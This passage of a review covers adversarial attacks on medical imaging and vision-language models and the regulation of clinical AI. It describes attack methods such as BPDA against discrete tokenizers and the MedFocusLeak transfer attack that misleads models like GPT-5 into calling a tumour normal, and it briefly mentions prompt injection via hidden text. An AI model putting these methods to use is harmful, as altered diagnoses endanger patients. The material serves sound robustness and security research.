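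Akıncı Hazır and Ayas (2025), in *Robustness of SEViT and MedViTV2 Models Under MI-FGSM Attacks*, later attacked SEViT and another medical image model, MedViTV2, with a version of FGSM that takes many steps with momentum. Accuracy fell from 90.00% for SEViT and 86.76% for MedViTV2 to as low as 0%. If the attack used the gradients of the whole SEViT model, the vote did not protect the model from an attacker who accounted for it.

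After adversarial training, SEViT reached 81.33% accuracy under attack and did better than MedViTV2. But Akıncı Hazır and Ayas retested the models with the same attack used in training, and their abstract doesn't report the clean accuracy afterwards or how much computation the training took. Because FGSM training can fail against stronger attacks, the 81.33% needs to be confirmed with AutoAttack.

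### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference such an attack can make. A discrete image tokenizer turns a scan into a sequence of codes from a fixed set, which a multimodal language model can process much as it processes text. A decoder can also turn the codes back into an image for an ordinary classifier to diagnose.

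The tokenizer rounds each internal vector to the nearest available code. A tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't change which code is nearest, so the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere, which is a case of gradient masking.

Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the real rounding step in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. If the tokenizer rounds 2.3 to 2, for example, the true slope is 0, but the attacker uses 1. The resulting gradient is only an approximation, but it often points in a harmful direction.

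Loughzali and colleagues tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. Three of their defences retrained the encoder (the part that produces the internal vectors), the decoder, or both. Against attacks that ignored the defence, the classifier's AUROC on the decoded images was between 0.858 and 0.996. Under BPDA, it fell to about 0.000 for three of the four tokenizers. For the fourth, FSQ, which rounds to fixed thresholds instead of learned codes, it was between 0.014 and 0.781 on the retinal and skin images.

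The retrained encoder also failed against a type of attack not used in its training. Its average AUROC was 0.800 to 0.915 under the type it was trained on, but about 0.000 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, except with FSQ, where it was around 0.25. Another defence added noise at the rounding step and took a vote. It worked fairly well against attacks that only scramble the codes, but AUROC fell to 0.000 under an attack that also used the diagnosis. These tests used only 128 images per dataset, but effects this large don't depend on a bigger sample.

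Models that answer questions in words have the same weakness. Loughzali and colleagues attacked LLaVA-Med, which answers questions about scans, using only the public weights of its tokenizer. At their largest attack budget, only 1% of its previously correct answers about scan type or body part were still correct. The attacked model also described advanced retinopathy in a healthy retina. They did not test any defence on LLaVA-Med.

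### A guarantee from random noise

Unlike a test with attacks, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the model gives the most common answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change to the image shorter than R can alter the result of the vote:

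R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius, measured as straight-line (L2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 when p is 0.5, 1.28 when p is 0.9 and 2.33 when p is 0.99.

Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The formula follows from the worst case, in which all the copies that get a different answer lie beyond a flat border and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. The border starts σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. When the centre reaches it, half of the copies lie on each side and the vote is tied.

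With a σ of 0.25 and a p of 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by c moves the image a distance of c × √150,528, or 388c. The guarantee therefore covers a c of at most 0.32/388 = 0.0008, which is about 0.2/255, or a fifth of a grey level. An FGSM perturbation at 4/255 moves the image a distance of 6.1, about 19 times the certified radius.

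The guarantee is more useful when the attacker changes only a few values. The same radius covers a change of about eight grey levels in each of any 100 values. Like FGSM, the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to clinical notes or diagnosis codes.

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the image. Even a σ of 0.25 equals 64 grey levels. Recent methods therefore remove the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, before the classifier processes the image. This lets a developer certify an existing transformer. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes tests of this approach on BEiT-large, a transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, with σ set to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The tests covered 250 photographs, so chance alone could shift a result by about 6 percentage points.

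Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the best results up to that point on ImageNet for L2 changes. The improvement came from training the classifier to handle the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports using much less computation and reaching higher certified accuracy, especially at large radii, than earlier diffusion methods that used a ViT with 81.35% clean accuracy.

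Those comparisons estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, because p can't be measured exactly. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. At a σ of 1.0, that covers a change of about 2/255 to every pixel value. Covering 4/255 would take a nearly unanimous vote at a σ of about 2.0, where the noise is twice as large as the range from black to white. The adversarially trained Swin-L keeps about 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but that accuracy isn't proven to hold against other attacks.

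Certified results on medical images are rare. Loughzali and colleagues computed certificates for the defence that adds noise at the rounding step, using 100 noisy copies per image. This noise enters after the encoder, so the certificates cover changes to the internal vectors, not to the pixels, and a tiny change in the pixels can cause a large change in those vectors. With the FSQ tokenizer, they certified at least 98% of the chest X-rays and retinal photographs, but accuracy on those images was 50%, no better than guessing.

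## Who could attack a clinical tool, and with what access

Defences take computing time and often reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so a hospital has to weigh them against the chance of an attack. To use FGSM on a clinical tool, an attacker needs the model's weights and a way to change the scanner's file before the model reads it, and few people have both.

### Who has the weights and who controls the input

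The table shows the access each group would normally have. Actual access depends on how the vendor and hospital set up the tool.

| Possible attacker | Model's weights | Exact input |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor staff | yes | only if scans pass through the vendor's servers |
| Hospital insider | rarely | yes, with permission to edit scans or records |
| Intruder on the imaging network | only by stealing them too | yes, after reaching the software that sends scans to the model |
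| Doctor or clinic claiming payment | no, the insurer has them | yes, for whatever they submit |
| Outsider, if the tool uses public weights | partly or fully | no |

Vendor staff are the most likely to have everything required for an FGSM attack, but they also have easier options. Someone who can edit scans on the vendor's server can probably edit the model's answers too. A hospital employee who wants to hide a mistake could rewrite the report without touching the scan.

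Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Healthcare Sector Records Tenfold Increase in Cyber-Attacks*, reports that the security company SonicWall recorded 264,000 events in the first five months of the year. That count suggests that many people try to break into hospital networks, but not that any of them want to fool a diagnostic model. An intruder who wants money can lock the hospital's files without knowing anything about the model.

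Public weights make the attacker's work easier. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out that nearly all of the most successful published medical image models started from one of a few networks pretrained on ImageNet. An attacker can download the same network and train it on similar scans. Some tools also contain a public component that the vendor never changed, and Loughzali and colleagues misled LLaVA-Med using only the public weights of one such component.

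### The argument from billing

The best-known argument for taking these attacks seriously is financial. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue that American healthcare already rewards people for shaping data to get the answer they want from an algorithm. Insurers use software, increasingly based on machine learning, to approve or refuse claims, and some doctors and hospitals respond by upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than they provided.

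Other cases are less clearly fraud. The Endocrine Society advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It recommended billing for the syndrome's component conditions, such as high blood pressure, instead. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the combination so that the insurer will pay.

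Finlayson and colleagues expect such tactics to become more technical as insurers add checks. Suppose an insurer requires a melanoma classifier to confirm that a mole needs removing. A dishonest clinic might first send photographs of another patient's mole. If the insurer then checks that each photograph shows the right patient, the clinic could add invisible noise to a genuine one. The noise would be hardest to catch in borderline cases, where doctors already disagree about the diagnosis.

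Drug companies and insurers, like doctors and clinics, can have a motive to attack a clinical tool. A company testing a drug could alter the scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures smaller tumours. In the 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues also imagine an insurer adding noise to retinal photographs to avoid paying for eye surgery.

Critics doubted that anyone would bother with an adversarial attack. Matthew Lungren, a Stanford specialist in medical imaging AI, told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that there are "a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". He still wanted much more rigorous testing of medical AI before release, including protection against adversarial attacks.

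Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the argument treats doctors as the attackers and mostly neglects insurers. A doctor may change an input to correct a model's mistake, which Slee calls a workaround. If no one knows the true diagnosis, nothing in the data separates a workaround from an attack. Finlayson and colleagues had suggested storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, when the scanner captures an image, so that a later mismatch would reveal tampering. Slee replies that such controls would also stop doctors from working around bad decisions and reduce them to supervised data entry.

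Finlayson (2019), the policy paper's lead author, conceded part of the criticism in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*. Finlayson called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. Finlayson also thought people were unlikely to use the attacks to hurt patients, since hackers have known how to attack pacemakers for over a decade and few seem motivated to do it.

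The billing argument offers a convincing motive for an attack but little reason to expect FGSM. Clinics don't have the weights of the insurer's model, and Finlayson found that most clinicians get no formal feedback on why an insurer refused a claim. They can try different codes or choose the most favourable of several photographs, and neither tactic needs a gradient. The target is also the insurer's model, not the hospital's diagnostic tool, although a misleading code could stay in the patient's record and affect a later risk score.

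### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the weights can still try a transfer attack. Mahmood and colleagues tested this for every pair of their models, on 1,000 photographs that both models classified correctly. They used FGSM, PGD and a multi-step attack with momentum, at the same budgets as in their white-box tests, and reported the result of whichever attack transferred best.

| Attack computed on | Used against | CIFAR-10: fooled (%) | CIFAR-100: fooled (%) | ImageNet: fooled (%) |
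|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M-R50x1 (large CNN) | ViT-L-16 | 5.7 | 15.5 | 11.8 |
| Larger BiT | ViT-L-16 | 13.7 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | BiT-M-R50x1 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 34.3 |
| ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | 88.9 | 93.2 | 39.6 |
| Separately trained ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-16 | 89.6 | 94.2 | not tested |

Attacks computed on BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 less than 16% of the time, but attacks computed on another ViT usually worked. An exception was the ImageNet ViT-L-16, which takes larger images. Attacks from ViT-B-16 fooled it only 39.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the version that takes smaller images. Transfer between the two BiT models on ImageNet was also weak, at 24.9% in one direction and 28.0% in the other.

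Bhojanapalli and colleagues found even weaker transfer with PGD at a budget of one grey level. Attacks computed on ResNets lowered ViT accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, and attacks computed on ViTs lowered ResNet accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The smaller budget probably explains much of the difference from Mahmood and colleagues, who allowed about 8 or 16 grey levels. In both studies, attacks computed on ViTs generally did more damage to large CNNs than attacks computed on large CNNs did to ViTs. Curl and colleagues reported far higher transfer rates on medical images, but those rates include images that the models may have got wrong before the attack, so they can't establish how well attacks transfer between the two architectures.

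Despite these results, an outsider could still attack a transformer by using another transformer as the substitute. Keeping the weights secret also gives little protection if the attacker can train a close copy. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) attacked three ResNet-50 classifiers using 20-step PGD with an ε of 0.02. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on every task when they computed it with the models' own weights. They then computed it on separately trained models with the same architecture.

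| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack from a separate model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 91.0 | 0.01 |
| Collapsed lung on chest X-rays | 94.9 | 15.1 |
| Melanoma | 87.6 | 37.9 |

The experiment included no transformers, but Mahmood and colleagues' results for the separately trained ViT-L-16 suggest that a close copy would also work against transformers.

Finlayson and colleagues also made visible patches that fool a model when added to any image. Patches made on a separate model left accuracy below 10% on all three tasks, while patches cut from ordinary medical images left it between 67.5% and 92.1%. If someone stuck such a patch on a camera lens, the hash would still match, because the picture would already be altered when the camera captured it.

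Because attacks transfer poorly between architectures, one possible defence is to keep a transformer and a CNN and choose between them at random for each image. On ImageNet, attacks computed on ViT-L-16 fooled that model every time but fooled a large BiT only 26.3% of the time, so their average success against the pair would be about 63%. An attacker with both sets of weights can do better. Mahmood and colleagues combined the two models' gradients into one attack, which succeeded 91.8% of the time.

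The pair of models did better against an attacker without the weights. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training data and could query the pair to train a substitute model. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. A hospital could consider using a pair if it expects outsiders to attack, but it would have to validate and maintain both models.

### A transfer attack on models that describe scans

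Newer medical tools often use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models without using their weights. The six included two specialised medical models and two closed models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose makers have since released newer ones.

The attack, MedFocusLeak, starts with a false but plausible diagnosis written by a language model. The researchers put this text on a blank white image and optimised it to make a target. A segmentation program then marks the medically important part of the scan, and the attack picks the ten largest square patches outside it. The attack changes the pixels in those patches over 300 small steps to bring four public image models' representations of the scan closer to those of the target. No pixel may change by more than 16/255.

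A second part of the objective draws the model's attention away from the disease:

L = log(attention on the important region) − log(attention on the altered background)

If the important region gets 80% of the attention and the background 20%, L is log 4, or about 1.39. When both get half, L is zero. The attack tries to minimize L on a substitute model, and its success depends on the real target responding similarly.

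Ghosh and colleagues tested 1,000 images and used GPT-4 to score how far each answer under attack departed from the original diagnosis, with penalties for absurd changes such as calling an X-ray an MRI. On chest X-rays, the average score was 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.80 for BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model. In one example, the attack changed the model's description of a brain scan from a possible tumour to normal.

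GPT-4 compared the attacked answer with the model's earlier answer, which may also have been wrong, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 46 points. Random variation between answers could also raise the score, though probably not by much, since one of the older attacks scored only 0.08 on GPT-5. The article also overstates its lead over earlier methods. It describes the combined score for GPT-5, 0.408, as nearly double the best earlier result of 0.225, but its table lists an earlier attack at 0.330. In the ultrasound results, the GPT-5 column heading includes the word "predicted", so it is unclear whether anyone measured those values.

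The perturbations were also somewhat visible. Three medical interns gave the attacked images an average quality rating of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means noticeable changes in an image that a doctor can still interpret and 5 means no visible difference. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, Gemini's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

Even so, the study shows that an attacker can affect a closed model's description of a scan by using only public models. The attacker still has to get the altered image into the system. MedFocusLeak also takes hundreds of steps and uses several substitute models, so its results don't show how well FGSM would transfer.

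### Has anyone attacked a clinical tool this way?

There appears to be no confirmed case of a gradient-based attack on a clinical tool in use. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a review from the same year, called the risk "somewhat theoretical at present".

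More recently, according to the *Incident Report* on one website, AI Security Wire, someone altered between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks at an unnamed NHS trust in the east of England. The trust reportedly confirmed this in May 2026. The attacker supposedly took over an account that moved images from the hospital's archive to the AI system. A single perturbation of at most 4/255, added to every image, made the model miss disease. Radiologists also reviewed all the cases, which would have limited the harm.

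The story is plausible, but no statement from the trust, the NHS or a regulator, and no independent press report, has turned up to support it. The page names neither the vendor nor any source, and it doesn't explain how the attacker obtained the weights or a good substitute. It also describes a perturbation designed to produce confident negative answers, yet says the vendor noticed an unusual number of scores in the middle of the range. Until someone confirms the incident, it is not evidence that such attacks happen.

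Evidence from other fields supports this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who summed up the industry view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection and adds that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, and found that some came from academics with no malicious purpose and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

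The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if people are likely to notice and report them. If people would recognise and report half of all attacks, the chance that five attacks leave no report is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they would report only one in a hundred, the chance that 100 attacks leave no report is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Hospitals may be closer to the second case, because an altered scan looks normal and a wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. Without a stored hash or an untouched copy, an investigator might have nothing to compare the scan with.

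Frequent, large attacks would probably have been discovered, so the record is decent evidence that they haven't happened. It is much weaker evidence that there haven't been a few careful ones.

Attackers also have easier ways to manipulate newer tools. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes how attackers with no technical skill can hide instructions in the text a language model reads. A hospital that uses such a model has more reason to expect this kind of attack than a gradient attack.

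### Rare attacks and ordinary changes in the data

Suppose a tool reads a million scans a year and someone attacks 100 of them. If the attack lowers accuracy on those scans by 30 percentage points, the tool makes 30 extra mistakes, and its overall accuracy falls by 0.003 percentage points.

If the hospital replaces a scanner that produces a tenth of its images, and the tool is one percentage point less accurate on images from the new machine, the tool will make 1,000 extra mistakes. That is more than 30 times as many as the attack causes, and it can happen without an attacker or access to the model's weights.

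The best argument for treating FGSM as a minor concern is that other problems can affect every patient, whereas an attack needs someone with the skill, the access and a reason. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest problem for medical AI, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" and put dataset shift first, meaning that the patients or images differ from those in the training data. Models can also learn accidental clues in place of signs of disease. Finlayson gave no figures to compare these risks.

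However, overall accuracy does not show which patients are harmed. Suppose 5,000 of the million scans show cancer and the attacker chooses all 100 targets from among them. The 30 extra mistakes would all be missed cancers, and sensitivity would fall by 0.6 percentage points, 200 times the fall in overall accuracy. Each targeted patient's chance of a missed cancer would rise by 30 percentage points. With a stronger attack such as PGD, the tool might miss nearly all 100 cancers.

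Routine monitoring would not reveal the attack. If the tool is normally about 90% accurate, chance alone typically shifts its accuracy on a million scans by about 0.03 percentage points, ten times the effect of the attack. A hospital worried about targeted attacks would do better to check whether files have changed than to monitor the tool's average accuracy.

Worst-case tests can also be useful when there is no attacker. Finlayson argues that they show when a model has failed to learn that certain changes should not matter. A benign mole is still benign if every pixel in its image changes by an invisible amount. Validation on a few thousand ordinary images may never include an input that exposes this failure, whereas an attack is a search for one. Developers can treat the result as a warning that the model relies on something other than what doctors see.

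A model's failure under FGSM does not show how it will handle images from a new scanner. As Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge, adversarial noise has almost no chance of occurring by accident. Models can also rank differently under adversarial attack than they do on ordinary image faults. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested ViTs and ResNets on photographs with 15 kinds of ordinary fault, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. Among models pretrained on the smallest collection of images, ViTs did worse than ResNets of similar size on these faults, although they had done better under FGSM and PGD. Among those pretrained on the largest collection, ViTs did better on most of the faults.

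Switching architectures may also help less with naturally difficult images than with attacks. Perturbations computed on a ResNet rarely fooled a ViT, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs also had difficulty with unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

A worst-case test is more useful to a hospital when it uses changes that could happen in practice. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested each photograph under 2,511 combinations of 9 horizontal shifts, 9 vertical shifts and 31 rotations, and counted the model as wrong if it misclassified the photograph under any of them. Both ViTs and ResNets were vulnerable, and ViTs with 32-pixel patches did worse than comparable ResNets. A hospital can run this test on pictures from its own cameras without access to the model's weights. The test covers both a clinic that deliberately photographs a mole at the most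 profitable angle and a nurse who uses that angle by chance.

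## What regulators ask of clinical AI

Neither US nor EU law requires the maker of a clinical tool to test its model with FGSM, PGD or any other named attack. The guidelines of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) don't require adversarial testing, although Soberano and Condes write in one place that they do and in another that they should. The EU's AI Act comes closest. From August 2028 it will require the makers of many medical devices to take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but it doesn't prescribe a test.

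### Which tools the FDA reviews

The FDA's device rules apply only to software that the law counts as a medical device. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision support software out of that category, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. Software must meet four conditions to be excluded. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or a signal acquisition system, according to the statute as quoted in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must also work with medical information about a patient, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional check the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

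The first condition settles most cases. A model that reads chest X-rays, retinal photographs or electrocardiograms is a device, whether it is a CNN or a transformer. A transformer that estimates readmission risk from a discharge summary can avoid being classified as a device if it meets the other three conditions, though a clinician may find it hard to check the basis of a large model's answer. An intensive care model that reads hourly vital signs is harder to classify, because readings from a bedside monitor might count as a signal.

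The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Its commissioner presented the change as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds that many existing policies remain. One relevant change, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), is that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Such software can still legally be a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to hold its maker to all the device rules. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

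Among the AI tools a hospital uses, those that read text and records are the least likely to have had an FDA review. FGSM results are also least informative for these tools, because words and diagnosis codes can't change by the small numerical steps that FGSM takes.

### Binding duties and recommendations

The binding US security rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA reads the internet condition broadly, so a device with a USB port meets it.

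Anyone who applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the sale. The applicant must also release updates and patches, supply a software bill of materials listing the device's software components, and have processes that provide reasonable assurance of security. None of these requirements mentions adversarial examples.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how makers can meet these duties. It is guidance that defines "should" as "suggested or recommended, but not required", and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The tests it recommends include scans for known weaknesses, code analysis, fuzz testing and penetration testing, but it doesn't list gradient attacks.

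Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed or unexpected data to see whether it fails. An FGSM image is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, so it isn't malformed. Adding random noise to valid images wouldn't help much, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Even years of fuzz testing could miss the change that FGSM finds in one step.

A penetration test is more promising, because testers look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They could use PGD or an attack designed for the tool's defences. The FDA asks for a report on the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. But the testers could spend all their time on passwords and network ports without testing the model.

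Two other recommendations apply more directly to an attack like FGSM. Makers should build a threat model, an account of what could go wrong and who could cause it. The FDA suggests assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter the data crossing it, including a scan on its way to the model. Makers should also use cryptographic checks to verify that incoming data has not changed in transit. Like the hash that Finlayson and colleagues suggested, such a check would reveal noise added after the camera or scanner recorded the image, but not a change made before then.

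The FDA also asks makers to judge how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past incidents, which it considers impossible. The lack of any confirmed gradient attack on a clinical tool is therefore a poor reason to leave such attacks out of a threat model. A maker could still argue that the attack is hard to carry out because few people have both the model's weights and access to its input.

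The guidance is less suited to changes in AI models. Its examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity the same. Retraining a transformer on new scans could fit that description, in which case the maker would file much less security documentation. But training alone can greatly change a model's robust accuracy, so a hospital can't assume that an attack result for one version still holds after an update.

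### A draft that names the attack

The FDA comes closer to the subject in a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices. Its list of threats includes "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs so that a model misclassifies them. FGSM is an example. The agency asks makers to explain how their security tests address the risks to the model, and it sets a minimum of two tests, fuzz testing and penetration testing. Even here, it doesn't ask for robust accuracy under a stated attack and budget.

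In its draft, the FDA says that to control model evasion, makers should "consider" adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns. A change of four grey levels per pixel would probably pass such checks. Adversarial training can help, but the FDA warns that it may lower accuracy and asks makers to explain how they handled the trade-off. The draft doesn't specify which attack to use in training or how to test the result. A maker could train on FGSM examples, retest with FGSM and report a large improvement, even if the model still failed under AutoAttack, as the small ViT trained on tissue images did.

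The draft gives more detail on ordinary changes in the data. The FDA suggests that validation at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and it asks for results by patient group, clinical site and equipment, such as camera brand. Where the risk justifies it, the FDA also asks makers to test how foreseeable changes in inputs affect the model's performance. These requests address dataset shift, which Finlayson ranked well above adversarial attacks.

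All of this is still a draft, marked "not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made the final version a priority for its 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The agency's priorities also include a first draft of guidance on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Guidance for makers of models that write descriptions of scans is therefore even less settled.

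Voluntary standards partly fill the gap. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* refers device makers to AAMI CR515:2025, a US standards body's document that gives detailed advice on threat models for machine-learning devices. In 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for robust cybersecurity practices but don't mention adversarial examples.

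### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Separately, they must resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses.

The maker must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks specific to AI. These include poisoning of training data, attacks on confidentiality, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

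"Where appropriate" lets the maker argue that a given measure isn't needed. The article also doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum robust accuracy. Under the article, the European Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards can add detail. A maker could try to meet the duty by securing the path from scanner to model, making the model more robust, or both.

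Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to conduct and document "adversarial testing" to find and reduce those risks. This duty falls on the developer of a large language model, not on a company that sells a pneumonia classifier, and it does not specify testing with small changes to pixels.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties to two dates:

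- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and pricing health insurance.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, including medical devices that need an outside assessment.

The second date covers most diagnostic AI. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. The regulation has no exemption like the one in the Cures Act, so a transformer that reads discharge summaries could avoid FDA review and still need this assessment in Europe.

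Tools already on sale when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The duties could change before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly.

Until then, the Medical Device Regulation imposes its own security duties. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and must state the IT security measures a hospital needs to run it. Devices must also protect, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. The regulation does not mention adversarial examples, but a manufacturer whose threat model includes altered scans would have to address them in its risk management.

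### What hospitals can read

The FDA publishes a summary for most device authorisations. In the 2025 draft, it recommends that the summary include the class of model, such as a convolutional network or a transformer, the training and validation data, the statistical confidence of the predictions and any plan for updates. The FDA doesn't ask for accuracy under attack. A hospital would learn that a tool uses a transformer, but evidence from photographs and scans suggests that this is a poor guide to its robustness. An outsider could use the same information to choose a substitute model for a transfer attack.

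We found no public device summary that reports an adversarial-example test, and no review that counts how many do. Makers may still run such tests without reporting them, because the FDA hasn't asked for the results and the summaries can leave out confidential commercial information.

The agency receives far more information than it publishes. The draft recommends describing the model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one, including how the software rescales its inputs. A reviewer with that information could tell whether an ε of 8/255 means eight grey levels or four, but a hospital that sees only the public summary could not.

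The FDA suggests that makers use security labelling to tell users about network ports, secure settings, log files, software components and the date when support ends. A hospital could use this information to protect the route by which scans reach the model, but it would still have to ask the vendor how the model behaves if that protection fails.

### One chest X-ray tool under both sets of rules

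Suppose a company adapts a ViT-B/16 to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The tool runs on a hospital server and receives scans over the network. It is 92% accurate on clean images and 80% accurate under FGSM at 2/255. The company has not tested it against any other attack.

In the United States the tool is a device because it analyses images. The company would probably file a 510(k), an application to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The network connection makes the tool a cyber device, so section 524B applies.

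| Part of the file | United States | European Union from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for handling security weaknesses after sale | required by section 524B | part of required risk management and monitoring |
| List of software components | required by section 524B | not named in the AI Act or the device regulation |
| Measures against adversarial examples | recommended in a draft | required "where appropriate" |
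| Test with a named attack and budget | not required | not required |
| Robustness level in the instructions for use | not requested | required |

The FGSM result alone would not satisfy any row of the table. In the United States, the company could add it to the security tests, where the FDA's list includes "robustness" without defining it. But it would not replace the fuzz test or the penetration test, or show that the tool can detect an altered scan. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption to counter a new threat. The agency may request further performance data and would probably refuse clearance if the data were inadequate. A reviewer could likewise ask for a PGD test of the X-ray model, although no rule requires the reviewer to ask.

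In Europe, the company would need a notified body's approval and one technical file covering both laws. Under the AI Act, the file must include the metrics the company used to assess robustness, with signed and dated test reports. A report of the FGSM result could be one of these. It would not fulfil Article 15 by itself, because the article requires protection against attacks and the result only measures the effect of one attack.

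The instructions for use are a bigger problem because they must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the company has tested and that users can expect. If a tool is 80% accurate under FGSM at 2/255 but 5% accurate under PGD at the same budget, stating that it stays 80% accurate under attack would mislead hospitals that rely on the statement. "80% under FGSM at 2/255, no stronger attack tested" would be accurate, but few buyers would understand how limited that assurance is.

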